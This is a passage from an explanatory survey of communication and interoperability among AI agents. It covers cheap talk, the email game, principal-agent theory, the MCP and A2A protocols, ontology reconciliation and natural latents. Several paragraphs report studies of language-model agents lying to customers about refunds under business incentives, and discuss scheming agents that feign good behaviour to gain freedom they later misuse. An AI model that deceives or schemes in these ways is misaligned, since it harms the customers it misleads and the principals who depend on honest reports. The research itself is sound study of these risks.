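Dafoe and colleagues say the fundamental problem of communication in mixed-motive settings is that agents have an incentive to deceive and risk being deceived. Several methods can reduce this problem.

A sender can sometimes prove what it says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which the sender may withhold information but can't lie. Suppose every supplier has a certificate that scores its gloves from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and hospitals pay more for gloves they expect to be better. If all suppliers kept their certificates secret, hospitals would assume an average score of 50, so every supplier above 50 would gain by publishing. Hospitals would then expect an average of 25 from the suppliers that stayed silent, and those above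 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until hospitals assume the worst of any supplier that stays silent.

The argument depends on hospitals knowing that every supplier has a certificate. Suppose half the suppliers, chosen at random, have none. Hospitals then can't tell whether a silent supplier has a low score or no certificate, so suppliers with scores below about 41 can stay silent without being identified. Hospitals will assume that any silent supplier has a score of about 41, the average for the whole silent group.

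A sender may also be unwilling to prove a claim because the proof would reveal too much, as Japan's war plans would have in 1904. Dafoe and colleagues see some promise in cryptographic methods that let others use information for one narrow purpose while the owner keeps the rest private. A supplier could, for instance, show that its costs are above a certain figure without disclosing its accounts. However, these methods can't show that the data entered were true.

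Repeated dealings can make even unverifiable reports believable. Suppose the hospital trusts the supplier's exact figures until it discovers a false one, and after that they use only the three ranges. With b = 0.05, the supplier gains at most 0.0025 once by lying and loses about 0.016 in every later month. It does better by being honest if the chance of doing business for another month is above about 14 per cent. Even with b = 0.25, where a single conversation conveys nothing, a chance of about 43 per cent is enough.

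These figures assume that the hospital always finds out what it needed and that the supplier's forecasts are perfect. If honest forecasts are sometimes wrong, the hospital can't easily distinguish a lie from a mistake. Records of past behaviour can still help. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents could declare their intentions in a game about sustainability. The declarations improved the group's result but also let agents mislead their neighbours. These lies were less effective when agents could take past actions into account.

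Penalties can deter lying even without a long relationship. In the example, any fine above 0.0025 would be enough if every lie came to light. If only one lie in ten did, the fine would have to be ten times as large. Small penalties may achieve little. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, its model becomes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. To punish a lie, a court or platform must also be able to establish what the sender knew, and a rule against false statements doesn't stop a sender from leaving out something important.

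Because the supplier's agent is a program rather than a person, the hospital could ask to inspect it. If its code plainly reported the true forecast, the hospital could believe it without a long relationship or a fine. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. The paper also argues that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that future models may do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. Checking can also take longer than doing the task. Full access would also expose the lowest price the supplier's agent would accept, so the supplier has a good reason to refuse even if its agent is honest.

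### Knowing that the other side knows

The hospital can interpret "high" correctly only because it knows the supplier's bias, and the supplier knows that the hospital knows. The philosopher David Lewis made this kind of shared knowledge central to his 1969 book *Convention*. In the usual definition, a fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

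Another philosopher, Robert Stalnaker, describes an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground. The participants need only accept it for the purposes of the conversation, so two negotiators can treat a sales forecast as common ground without either being convinced it is right. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground. They use signals such as nodding, repeating a phrase or asking a question until both have enough evidence that they understand each other.

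Dafoe and colleagues draw on Stalnaker and Clark in their account of communication. They treat common ground as an investment whose value depends on how the agents will use it. Scuba divers need only a few hand signs with precise meanings, while American Sign Language takes much longer to learn but can express almost anything. The speed of the channel also matters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, which led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline.

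Two agents can lack common knowledge even when they have a fast channel. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that this can be a serious problem even when neither agent has a reason to lie. Suppose the supplier can send gloves by road or rail, and the hospital must send its van to the road depot or the railway station. The road is open with probability 0.51 and otherwise blocked, and only the supplier's agent knows which. Each agent gets 2 if both choose road when the road is open, or both choose rail when the road is blocked. An agent that chooses rail when the road is open, or when the other has chosen road, loses 4. Otherwise, an agent gets 0.

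If the road is blocked, the supplier's mail program automatically sends a message. The hospital's program confirms it, the supplier's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing, which happens to one message in 100. Each agent sees only how many messages its own program has sent. One might expect them to choose rail after a few confirmations, but perfectly rational agents never do:

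1. If the supplier's program has sent nothing, the road is open, so the supplier chooses road.
2. If the hospital's program has sent nothing, either the road is open (probability 0.51) or it is blocked and the message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The road is almost certainly open, so the hospital chooses road.
3. If the supplier's program has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation went missing. A missing message is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message arrived. In that case the hospital has chosen road. By choosing rail, the supplier would have a better than even chance of losing 4 and at most a slightly smaller chance of gaining 2, so it chooses road.
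4. If the hospital's program has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it is slightly more likely that its confirmation went missing than that the reply did. The supplier has then chosen road, so the hospital does too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version with the same probabilities. After 50 confirmations, both agents know that the road is blocked and each knows that the other knows, but both still choose the road and get nothing.

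The agents would do better without confirmations. Suppose the supplier's program sends only one message, the supplier then chooses rail, and the hospital chooses rail if the message arrives. The supplier can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so neither side has a reason to depart from this plan. A mediator who informs both players in the same way could also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), such players can coordinate if messages rarely fail, even though neither knows whether the other has heard. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the problem also arises outside Rubinstein's particular set-up, with more realistic timing and in some larger groups.

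Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and people seldom reason through such a long chain. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels of knowing what others know may be enough in practice, or that eye contact may establish shared knowledge at once. In the mail game, an agent that stopped checking after one confirmation would usually succeed if its partner did the same. More shared knowledge can also do harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, selfish players can reason backward from the last round and conclude that they should defect from the start only if they have at least as many levels of shared knowledge about the length as there are rounds.

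### Are language models honest when lying would pay?

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's model. They told each model the state, its own bias (b) and the payoffs, and asked it to write a short message. They then estimated how much a receiver could learn from the messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the averages because it often failed to follow the required format. At b = 0.12, theory allows messages to distinguish at most two ranges of the state, and the best equilibrium scores 0.18. The remaining seven models averaged 0.82.

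The models were informative but not exactly truthful. They typically reported the true state plus their bias, so if the hospital needed 400 cases and b = 0.12, a model would report 520. A hospital that believed this number would order exactly what the supplier wanted. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, so it learned to subtract the bias, and the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made little difference.

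When the researchers told the models how many ranges the best equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often stated the correct range, while the other four never did. The reasoning models may have worked out the answer or remembered a textbook formula, but they didn't use ranges unprompted. However, using ranges would have increased their losses against a receiver that already knew how to correct their messages, so the experiment can't show how they would behave when vagueness would help them.

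A test of outright lying is less reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents for companies that would profit by denying customers what they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the model had to answer a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. The study counted lies only when the model had answered correctly, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation.

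When the models had a business incentive but no instruction to lie, they lied in about a quarter of cases on average. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. Instructing the models to deny the entitlement and invent a reason raised the average to about 69 per cent, though GPT-5.5 still didn't lie. With the least trusting customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of lying rose from 9 to 88 per cent, so a company's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model.

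The customer was another AI agent, which could look up the policy and the record at any time but was designed to do so less often when it trusted the company's agent. Trust had almost no effect on how often the models lied, but it greatly affected how often their lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told without instruction succeeded 18 per cent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. The direction of this result is unsurprising given the customer's design, but it does show that verifiable disclosure protects a receiver only if the receiver checks.

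The researchers also looked for traces of deception inside two of the models. When instructed to deny that someone was eligible, the models showed a weaker internal signal associated with "yes, eligible" as they began to answer. This is a modest step towards inspecting an agent's honesty, but the researchers warn that the signal doesn't directly measure belief or intent.

Messages can also change behaviour without anyone learning much from them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had copies of four small models play four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with or without a non-binding message before each round. With messages, agents switched actions between rounds 19 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent, and mutual cooperation rose by at least 26 percentage points in every game. However, two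 of the models had switched in more than 90 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk, even in a game where one action was always better. For these models, the messages may mainly have interrupted a mechanical habit of switching, so the result is weak evidence that the agents believed each other.

### Agents as employees

Problems of belief also arise inside a single organisation, when one agent gives work to others and can't see everything they do. Rauba and colleagues propose treating such systems as principal-agent problems, which economists have long studied in relations between employers and workers. They use "principal" for whoever delegates the task, including a supervising AI agent. The approach applies when the agents know things the principal doesn't and have somewhat different goals. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what it gets.

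Economists distinguish two sources of agency loss. Adverse selection comes from hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows before the sale about a defect that the buyer can't see. Moral hazard comes from hidden action, as when an employee puts in less effort and the employer can't tell. A warranty can help with adverse selection, because it is expensive to offer on a bad car.

Tying pay to results can help with hidden action. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold miner who finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 by working hard and 1/3 by slacking, and otherwise finds $500 worth. The employer sees only the gold, so a fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. If the employer pays a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard raises the miner's expected bonus from $33 to $67, so it is worthwhile if the extra effort costs the miner less than $33. The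 employer's expected profit then rises from $1,000 to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

Rauba and colleagues apply the same distinction to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal doesn't share. They treat it as moral hazard when an agent is already secretly working against its principal, and as adverse selection when an agent behaves well to gain trust and more freedom, which it plans to misuse later. They suggest adapting remedies such as audits, reputation systems and tests that induce agents to reveal their type.

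One objection is that language models aren't the rational agents of economic theory. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train these models to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may fit them better than it fits people. The evidence is mixed. Huynh and colleagues found that several models hardly changed their contributions when the stakes changed. But in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, a bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output.

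Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything their agents do. They argue that monitoring will always take effort, and that a supervisor who had to follow every step would gain little by delegating. This is persuasive for routine work, although a supervisor can learn a good deal from occasional spot checks.

It is less clear how a principal could reward an AI agent. The bonus in the simulated company was only a number in the instructions, and it worked to the extent that the agents cared about the score they had been told to maximise. A scheming agent pursues some other goal, so a higher score may not motivate it. To design an effective reward, the principal would have to know what the agent wants, which a scheming agent has reason to hide. Limits on what the agent can do don't require this knowledge, and Rauba and colleagues also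 count them as tools of mechanism design.

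## Interoperability: exchanging messages without sharing concepts or goals

Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange messages in a shared format and act on them while each keeps its own concepts and objectives. A trading partner can often know much less about an agent than a principal must know to reward it well. For example, a hospital's agent can buy gloves from a supplier's agent without knowing how that agent describes a glove or how much profit it seeks.

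Agents can share more or less of such a format:

| Level | What the agents share | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | How to build and read a message | The supplier's program can't find the quantity in an order |
| Vocabulary | What the words and numbers refer to | One program's "case" holds ten boxes and the other's holds twenty |
| Commitments | What a message binds its sender to do | The hospital treats a quote of $90 as a firm offer and the supplier treats it as an estimate |

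Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. The programs that read "03/04" as different days shared a syntax but not a vocabulary. Two agents can agree on what "$90 a case" refers to but disagree about whether the supplier has to sell at that price. Agents can agree at every level without wanting the same thing.

### Two programs and a circuit board

In *An Agent-Based Framework for Interoperability*, Genesereth describes two design programs that need to exchange the positions of chips on a circuit board. The program on a Macintosh stores each position as a single number, 65,536 × column + row. The program on a Unix workstation stores the row and the column separately. For a chip in column 3, row 7, the Macintosh program therefore stores 196,615 and the Unix program stores the pair (7, 3).

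Dividing the number by 65,536 converts it into a pair, with the whole part of the result as the column and the remainder as the row. For 196,615, the column is 3 and the row is 7, because 3 × 65,536 is 196,608. This works only if row numbers stay between 0 and 65,535. Row 65,536 of column 3 would come out as row 0 of column 4.

A converter also needs facts that the formula leaves out: which number in the Unix pair is the row, whether each program counts from 0 or 1, and from which corner of the board it counts. If one program counts rows from the top and the other from the bottom, the converter also needs the number of rows on the board, which neither program includes in its messages.

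Two programmers could resolve this quickly, but Genesereth wanted the programs to do it themselves. Each program would describe its own notation in a common language, for example by publishing the equation above. A system program called a facilitator would then deduce the translation. The facilitator could also hold a message that gave only a chip's row until another message supplied the column, then send the full position to a program that requires both. For ten programs that all use different notations, programmers would write ten descriptions instead of a two-way converter for each of the 45 pairs.

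In Genesereth's scheme, programs give up their autonomy to the facilitator and must meet its requests whenever they can. This suits design programs inside one company better than it suits a hospital and a supplier, which each want to be able to refuse. Genesereth recognises that agents in general may decline a request or negotiate for payment, but his scheme for software agents excludes this.

### What a sender is committed to

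Genesereth's common language came out of research funded by the American defence department. Its outer layer, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), labels each message by type. "Tell" marks a statement, "ask-if" marks a question, and "subscribe" marks a request for updates whenever something changes. An inner layer expresses the content in formal logic, using words from a shared dictionary. The dictionary can include several ways of describing the same thing, such as two coordinate systems, as long as it also defines how they relate.

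KQML soon split into dialects, and agents from different projects couldn't understand each other. In the late 1990s, an industry body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), tried to prevent this by giving every type of message a precise meaning based on the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent could "inform" another of something only if it believed the statement and didn't think the other already knew it.

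The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether an agent was following such rules. Suppose the supplier's agent reports that the gloves have left the warehouse. To find out whether it complied with the standard, the hospital would have to establish what the agent believed. Most programs contain nothing labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs might still act differently. If a deal went wrong, the parties couldn't work out whose program had broken the rules. Singh concludes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit independent agents built in different ways.

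The rules also ban some useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, the hospital's agent may want to write "so the price is $90" to record the agreement. The supplier's agent already knows the price, so FIPA's condition forbids the message. In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) still calls compliance "impossible" under this approach.

Singh instead proposes defining a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. A quote of $90 could mean that the supplier must sell at $90 if the hospital accepts within two days. Anyone with a record of the messages and the sale can check whether the supplier kept this commitment, without looking inside its program. Commitments also help with claims that are hard to verify. The hospital can't tell whether the supplier believes its own forecast that the hospital will need 800 cases, but it can ask the supplier to promise to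 take back any unused cases.

Language models have weakened Singh's objection a little, because asking one a neutral question can reveal what information it has, as in the customer-service experiment. But a supplier's agent could give the hospital a false answer to that question too, and commitments still need an enforcer.

### The protocols in use now

Two of the main current protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), specify less of what messages mean than KQML and FIPA did. The designers of the newer protocols could leave much of the meaning to ordinary language, because agents can now read it.

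MCP connects an agent to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides tools, such as a search of the supplier's stock. The agent's software fetches the list of tools and calls the one it needs. Before MCP, developers had to connect every model to every service separately. A common standard ideally reduces n × m connections to n + m, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. Five models and 40 services would then need 45 pieces of software instead of 200.

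Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Its largest revision so far came out on 28 July 2026. Earlier versions could require a server to keep track of its conversation with each client, because MCP's designers had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026). Each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it, so a company can spread requests over many machines. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, by the lead maintainers, announced a schedule of two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

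Adoption has been rapid. @IT cites an official July figure of nearly 500 million monthly downloads for the main development kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

A2A is a protocol for agents that work for different organisations or come from different vendors. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do. Another agent can then find it, hand it a task and collect the result (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A2A has had the same host organisation as MCP since 27 August 2026, when A2A Protocol published *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

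More than 150 organisations backed A2A by April 2026, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Ungovernable By Definition*, but Rijo reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms used it. Both figures may be right, since a company can easily back a standard without building anything on it.

Even a shared protocol can fail at the level of syntax when its users have different versions. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the label for a task in progress from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A v1.0*). A program written for the old label may not recognise the new one, although both mean the same thing.

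These protocols leave a lot undecided. MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool that checks deliveries, but the tool's developer decides what counts as a delivery and how accurately to describe it. A2A lets the supplier's agent report on an order's progress but doesn't settle what the supplier owes if the report is wrong. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) also lists messaging between agents and agent identity among the priorities for future work on MCP.

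Other projects fill some of the gaps. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator owns, so the hospital can check that a message comes from the supplier's agent. But as It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* points out, the service establishes only who an agent is, and the receiving system must decide what to let it do. Contracts outside the protocols still handle most commitments.

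The protocols probably spread more easily because they specify so little. AI Central reports that Huawei, Alibaba and OpenAI all launched agent platforms using MCP in September 2026, although they run on different chips, use different models and serve different markets. If MCP had required them to agree on a common set of concepts, or on who is liable for an agent's mistakes, they might not have adopted it yet.

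### Agents that build their own translator

An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. If two agents have different ontologies, a shared message format isn't enough, and somebody has to work out how their concepts correspond. For more than 20 years, researchers have wanted agents to do this themselves. In *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents*, Bailin and Truszkowski had agents check their interpretations with each other and ask for clarification while searching two scientific archives, one run by NASA and the other by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Other researchers were trying either to build a near-universal model of concepts or to develop common languages within particular communities. Bailin and Truszkowski argued that agents would also need something like people's ability to look for shared meaning across the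 boundaries between communities.

Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, propose a version for agents built on language models. Their subject is the software that runs telecommunications networks, where engineers now connect different data formats by hand. The proposed process has four steps:

1. Each agent spells out the concepts implicit in its own data format.
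2. The agents discuss their differences in ordinary language, using descriptions, examples and reference works, and can put questions to a human expert.
3. They generate a translator, which is a conventional program with fixed rules.
4. They test it by translating data into the other format and back again. A faithful translator returns the original.

The language models work only while the agents set up or revise the translator. Everyday messages then pass through it cheaply and predictably.

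The agents may use different names for the same thing, which a dictionary entry can fix. They may also arrange the same information differently, like the two circuit-board programs, and then they need a rule for converting one structure into the other. The hardest case is a concept that one side lacks. Janz and colleagues give an example from optical networks, where one of two established data formats includes a "tunnel termination point" and the other has no direct counterpart.

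An agent that lacks a concept can refuse it, but the other side may then lose information it needs. The agent can also apply a fixed policy, such as always following a particular source, or ask a person. Where the available descriptions allow it, Janz and colleagues prefer that the agent add the concept to its own ontology and record the change. This goes beyond interoperability in the strict sense because it changes one side's concepts.

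Janz and colleagues admit that if an agent has no basis for a concept, no amount of explanation will supply one. The agents must then report the gap instead of inventing a match. This rule is sensible, but it depends on agents recognising what they don't understand. Janz and colleagues leave that to the agents' judgement at the time, even though they list misplaced confidence among the known risks of language models.

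Their test has a weakness too. Suppose a converter for the circuit board swaps row and column in both directions. It turns 196,615 into (3, 7) instead of (7, 3), then turns (3, 7) back into 196,615. It passes the test but puts almost every chip in the wrong place. Janz and colleagues recognise the wider problem, warning that "denotation is not behaviour", so agreement on what a term means doesn't settle how each side uses it. They want developers to test a translator in the setting where it will operate, but they prescribe the same round trip for this. Somebody would have to compare the output with an actual board to catch the swapped coordinates.

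The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The current version dates from 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. It is an individual submission by employees of Huawei, Ciena and Telefónica, and such drafts have no formal standing at the IETF. It offers three sketches of how the process might work but no experimental results, so it is not evidence that agents can reconcile their ontologies reliably.

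Other drafts differ on how much agents should share beforehand. Janz and Peters (2026) argue in *Shared Reference Lexicons for Agent-to-Agent Model Reconciliation in Network Management* that a thin list of well-defined names could be enough for agents that can talk. In *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a common ontology model and rules for aligning ontologies that differ from it.

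### Cooperation without consensus

People often work together without agreeing on what they are working on. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how changing environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Amateur collectors enjoyed the work and shared her concern for conservation, trappers wanted money, and university administrators wanted a respected institution.

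Star and Griesemer explain their cooperation partly by boundary objects, which several groups can use for their own purposes but which stay recognisably the same as they pass from one group to another. A specimen was a source of income to a trapper and ecological evidence to Grinnell. Maps of California were also boundary objects. Collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Grinnell also gave collectors standard forms and strict instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they had caught it, which they could follow without accepting the theory behind them.

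The historian Peter Galison describes something similar in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. Drawing on anthropologists' accounts of peoples who agree on the terms of an exchange but disagree about what the goods mean or are worth, he calls the setting for such an exchange a trading zone. One of his main cases is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields and engineers in terms of circuits. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to express the results of his field calculations as equivalent circuits, which the engineers could use directly in their designs without following the calculations. Galison compares such limited shared languages to pidgins, the simplified languages that traders develop, which can grow into full languages.

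Like Grinnell's forms, MCP and A2A prescribe how to pass something on and leave each side free to understand it in its own way. The historical cases only partly support the conclusion that agents seldom need more than this, because in both cases people could check what they received. Grinnell could see whether a skull was intact and a label was complete, whatever the trapper thought of the animal. The engineers could build a radar set and find out whether it worked. Both groups also had someone in charge who could settle an argument, which a hospital and an independent supplier don't have.

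### When "delivered" means two things

Suppose the hospital orders 100 cases of gloves at $90 each and agrees to pay for whatever the supplier delivers. The supplier's program marks an order as "delivered" when the driver leaves it at the loading bay. The hospital's program marks it as "delivered" once staff have counted the cases into the storeroom. The driver arrives on Friday evening, rain ruins 12 cases over the weekend, and the staff count the other 88 on Monday. The supplier bills the hospital for $9,000, but the hospital believes it owes $7,920.

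Neither program has broken the protocol. The messages were in the right format, and a translator that matched "delivered" with "delivered" would pass every round-trip test. The two agents may have completed hundreds of orders without trouble, because the two meanings lead to the same payment as long as the gloves survive the weekend. Now that the payments differ by $1,080, each side has a reason to insist on its own meaning, even if both used the word honestly.

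Sharing so little may still have been a reasonable choice. If only one order in 100 suffers such damage, the ambiguity puts an average of $10.80 per order in dispute, and negotiating a precise definition for every word in the contract could easily cost more. Precise definitions are more likely to be worth negotiating if the goods are expensive vaccines that spoil within hours, or if one side can exploit the ambiguity. A supplier that knew how the hospital used the word could leave every order at the bay on Friday evening and let the hospital bear the risk.

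The agents could prevent the dispute without sharing a whole ontology. They could replace "delivered" with two terms, "left at the bay" and "counted in", and agree which one triggers payment and who bears any loss in between. Merchants have long used the same remedy. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes Incoterms, a short list of standard trade terms that fix the point at which the risk of loss passes from seller to buyer.

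The difficulty is knowing which words need this treatment. An agent that meets an unfamiliar term can ask about it, as Bailin and Truszkowski's agents did. But the hospital's agent has no obvious reason to ask what "delivered" means, because its own meaning for the word has always worked.

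## Translation: when one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

Two agents can predict the same observations and still sort things into different categories. *Ontological Mediation* (Campbell, Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1995) gives the example of two programs that classify the same produce, where one counts tomatoes as fruit and the other as vegetables. The programs may agree on the colour, price and shelf life of every tomato and differ only in how they group things.

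A translation maps one agent's concepts to another's so that statements keep their meaning. It doesn't change either agent's objectives. Here the second program's "vegetable" becomes "vegetable or tomato" in the first program's terms. Agents can also differ in their most general categories. Campbell and colleagues compared these categories in CYC and Penman, two large ontologies of the time, and found very little obvious overlap. CYC even classed a person as a kind of process. The researchers thought agents could often ignore such differences, because a conversation about engineering rarely depends on what kind of thing a person is. But their demonstration handled only words with an exact counterpart, and they were still working on more complicated translations.

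### Quine's doubt and Davidson's reply

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that any translation is uniquely correct. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who has no dictionary and hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide how to translate "the same". Any of the three readings can fit the answers if that phrase is translated to suit it. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and yet contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

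Programs that learn from examples face a similar problem. *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System* (Williams, 2004) describes agents that learn how their users sort web pages. To find out whether another agent shares a concept, an agent sends it a few example pages. The other agent sorts them by its own rules, answers yes, maybe or no, and may return examples of its own for the first agent to check. Some of the learned rules were strange. One put a page in the category for pet dogs if it contained "because" and did not contain "danny". Such a rule has nothing to do with dogs, but it can agree with a sensible rule on all the pages the agents exchange.

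The philosopher Donald Davidson replied to Quine in a series of essays in the 1970s. He pointed out that an interpreter at first knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. An unfamiliar sentence uttered in bright sunshine could be a true remark about the sun or a mistaken one about rain. Davidson argued that the interpreter has to assume the speaker is right about most ordinary matters, because otherwise nothing the speaker did would be evidence of what the words meant. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

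Davidson also argued that people can disagree only against a background of agreement. If someone denied that tomatoes are red, edible, grown on plants or sold by grocers, we would conclude that they were talking about something else. He therefore thought the idea of a wholly untranslatable language made no sense. He accepted that some choice between translation manuals would remain, but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers.

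Davidson's reply doesn't specify how much two agents must agree on, or which of their concepts can then be translated. It also works better for honest speakers than for those who, like the supplier, may have an incentive to mislead.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when this kind of translation is possible for some concepts. Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make identical predictions but have completely different internal structures. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its model to explain what it does observe. They ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of another agent Bob's latent, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

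Call the two observed parts of the world X₁ and X₂. The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Once an agent knows the latent, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** The latent can be recovered from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets them. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, observing the molecules' movements in one portion gives almost no information about those in a distant portion.

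The central theorem is that a redundant latent is always a function of a mediating one. Suppose Alice's latent L is redundant and Bob's latent M mediates, and that for some value of M, L could still be either 0 or 1, with probability p of being 1. Reading L from X₁ would then give 1 with probability p, and so would reading it from X₂. Because M mediates, the two readings would be independent, so they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p). But because L is redundant, both readings always give its true value, so they can never differ. Therefore p is 0 or 1, and each value of M allows only one value of L.

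An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent both read weekly reports from two clinics. The north clinic's report is the observation X₁ = (s, a), where s is 1 if there is a flu wave in the region and a is 1 if the north clinic's manager was on duty. The south clinic's report is the observation X₂ = (s, b), where b is 1 if the south clinic's manager was on duty. The three bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

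The hospital's agent uses the latent s. Given s, the reports differ only in a and b, which are independent, so s mediates. Either report reveals s, so it is also redundant. The supplier's agent instead sorts weeks into four types:

| Supplier's type | Flu wave (s) | North manager on duty (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Amber | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 |

The supplier's latent is (s, a) with different labels. It mediates because it determines everything in the north clinic's report, so that report can't add any information about the south clinic's report. But it isn't redundant, because the south clinic's report doesn't determine a. As the theorem requires, the hospital's concept is a function of the supplier's, with "flu wave" meaning "red or amber". The reverse translation fails because, if the hospital's agent says there is a flu wave, the supplier's agent can't tell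 whether the week is red or amber.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediating latent Bob might use, her latent must be natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each one mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition. In the example, an agent whose latent was (s, b) could not express the supplier's four types. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in their labels, like Davidson's two temperature scales.

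### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the agents make the same predictions, assigning the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. This agreement is narrower and more testable than Davidson's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal account of the theorem, says that whenever the two agents try to set up a bet, they find that their odds are about the same. If the supplier's agent believed that clinics exaggerate flu and the hospital's agent didn't, the guarantee would no longer hold.

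The agents must also divide the observations into the same two parts, and each agent must have a latent that explains the whole connection between those parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. Suppose each clinic reports only a flu test that is wrong one time in ten. The flu wave still explains why the two results tend to match, but neither result alone is enough to tell whether there is one. No other variable works either, because the tests sometimes disagree. Only a constant could always be read from each result alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the results usually agree.

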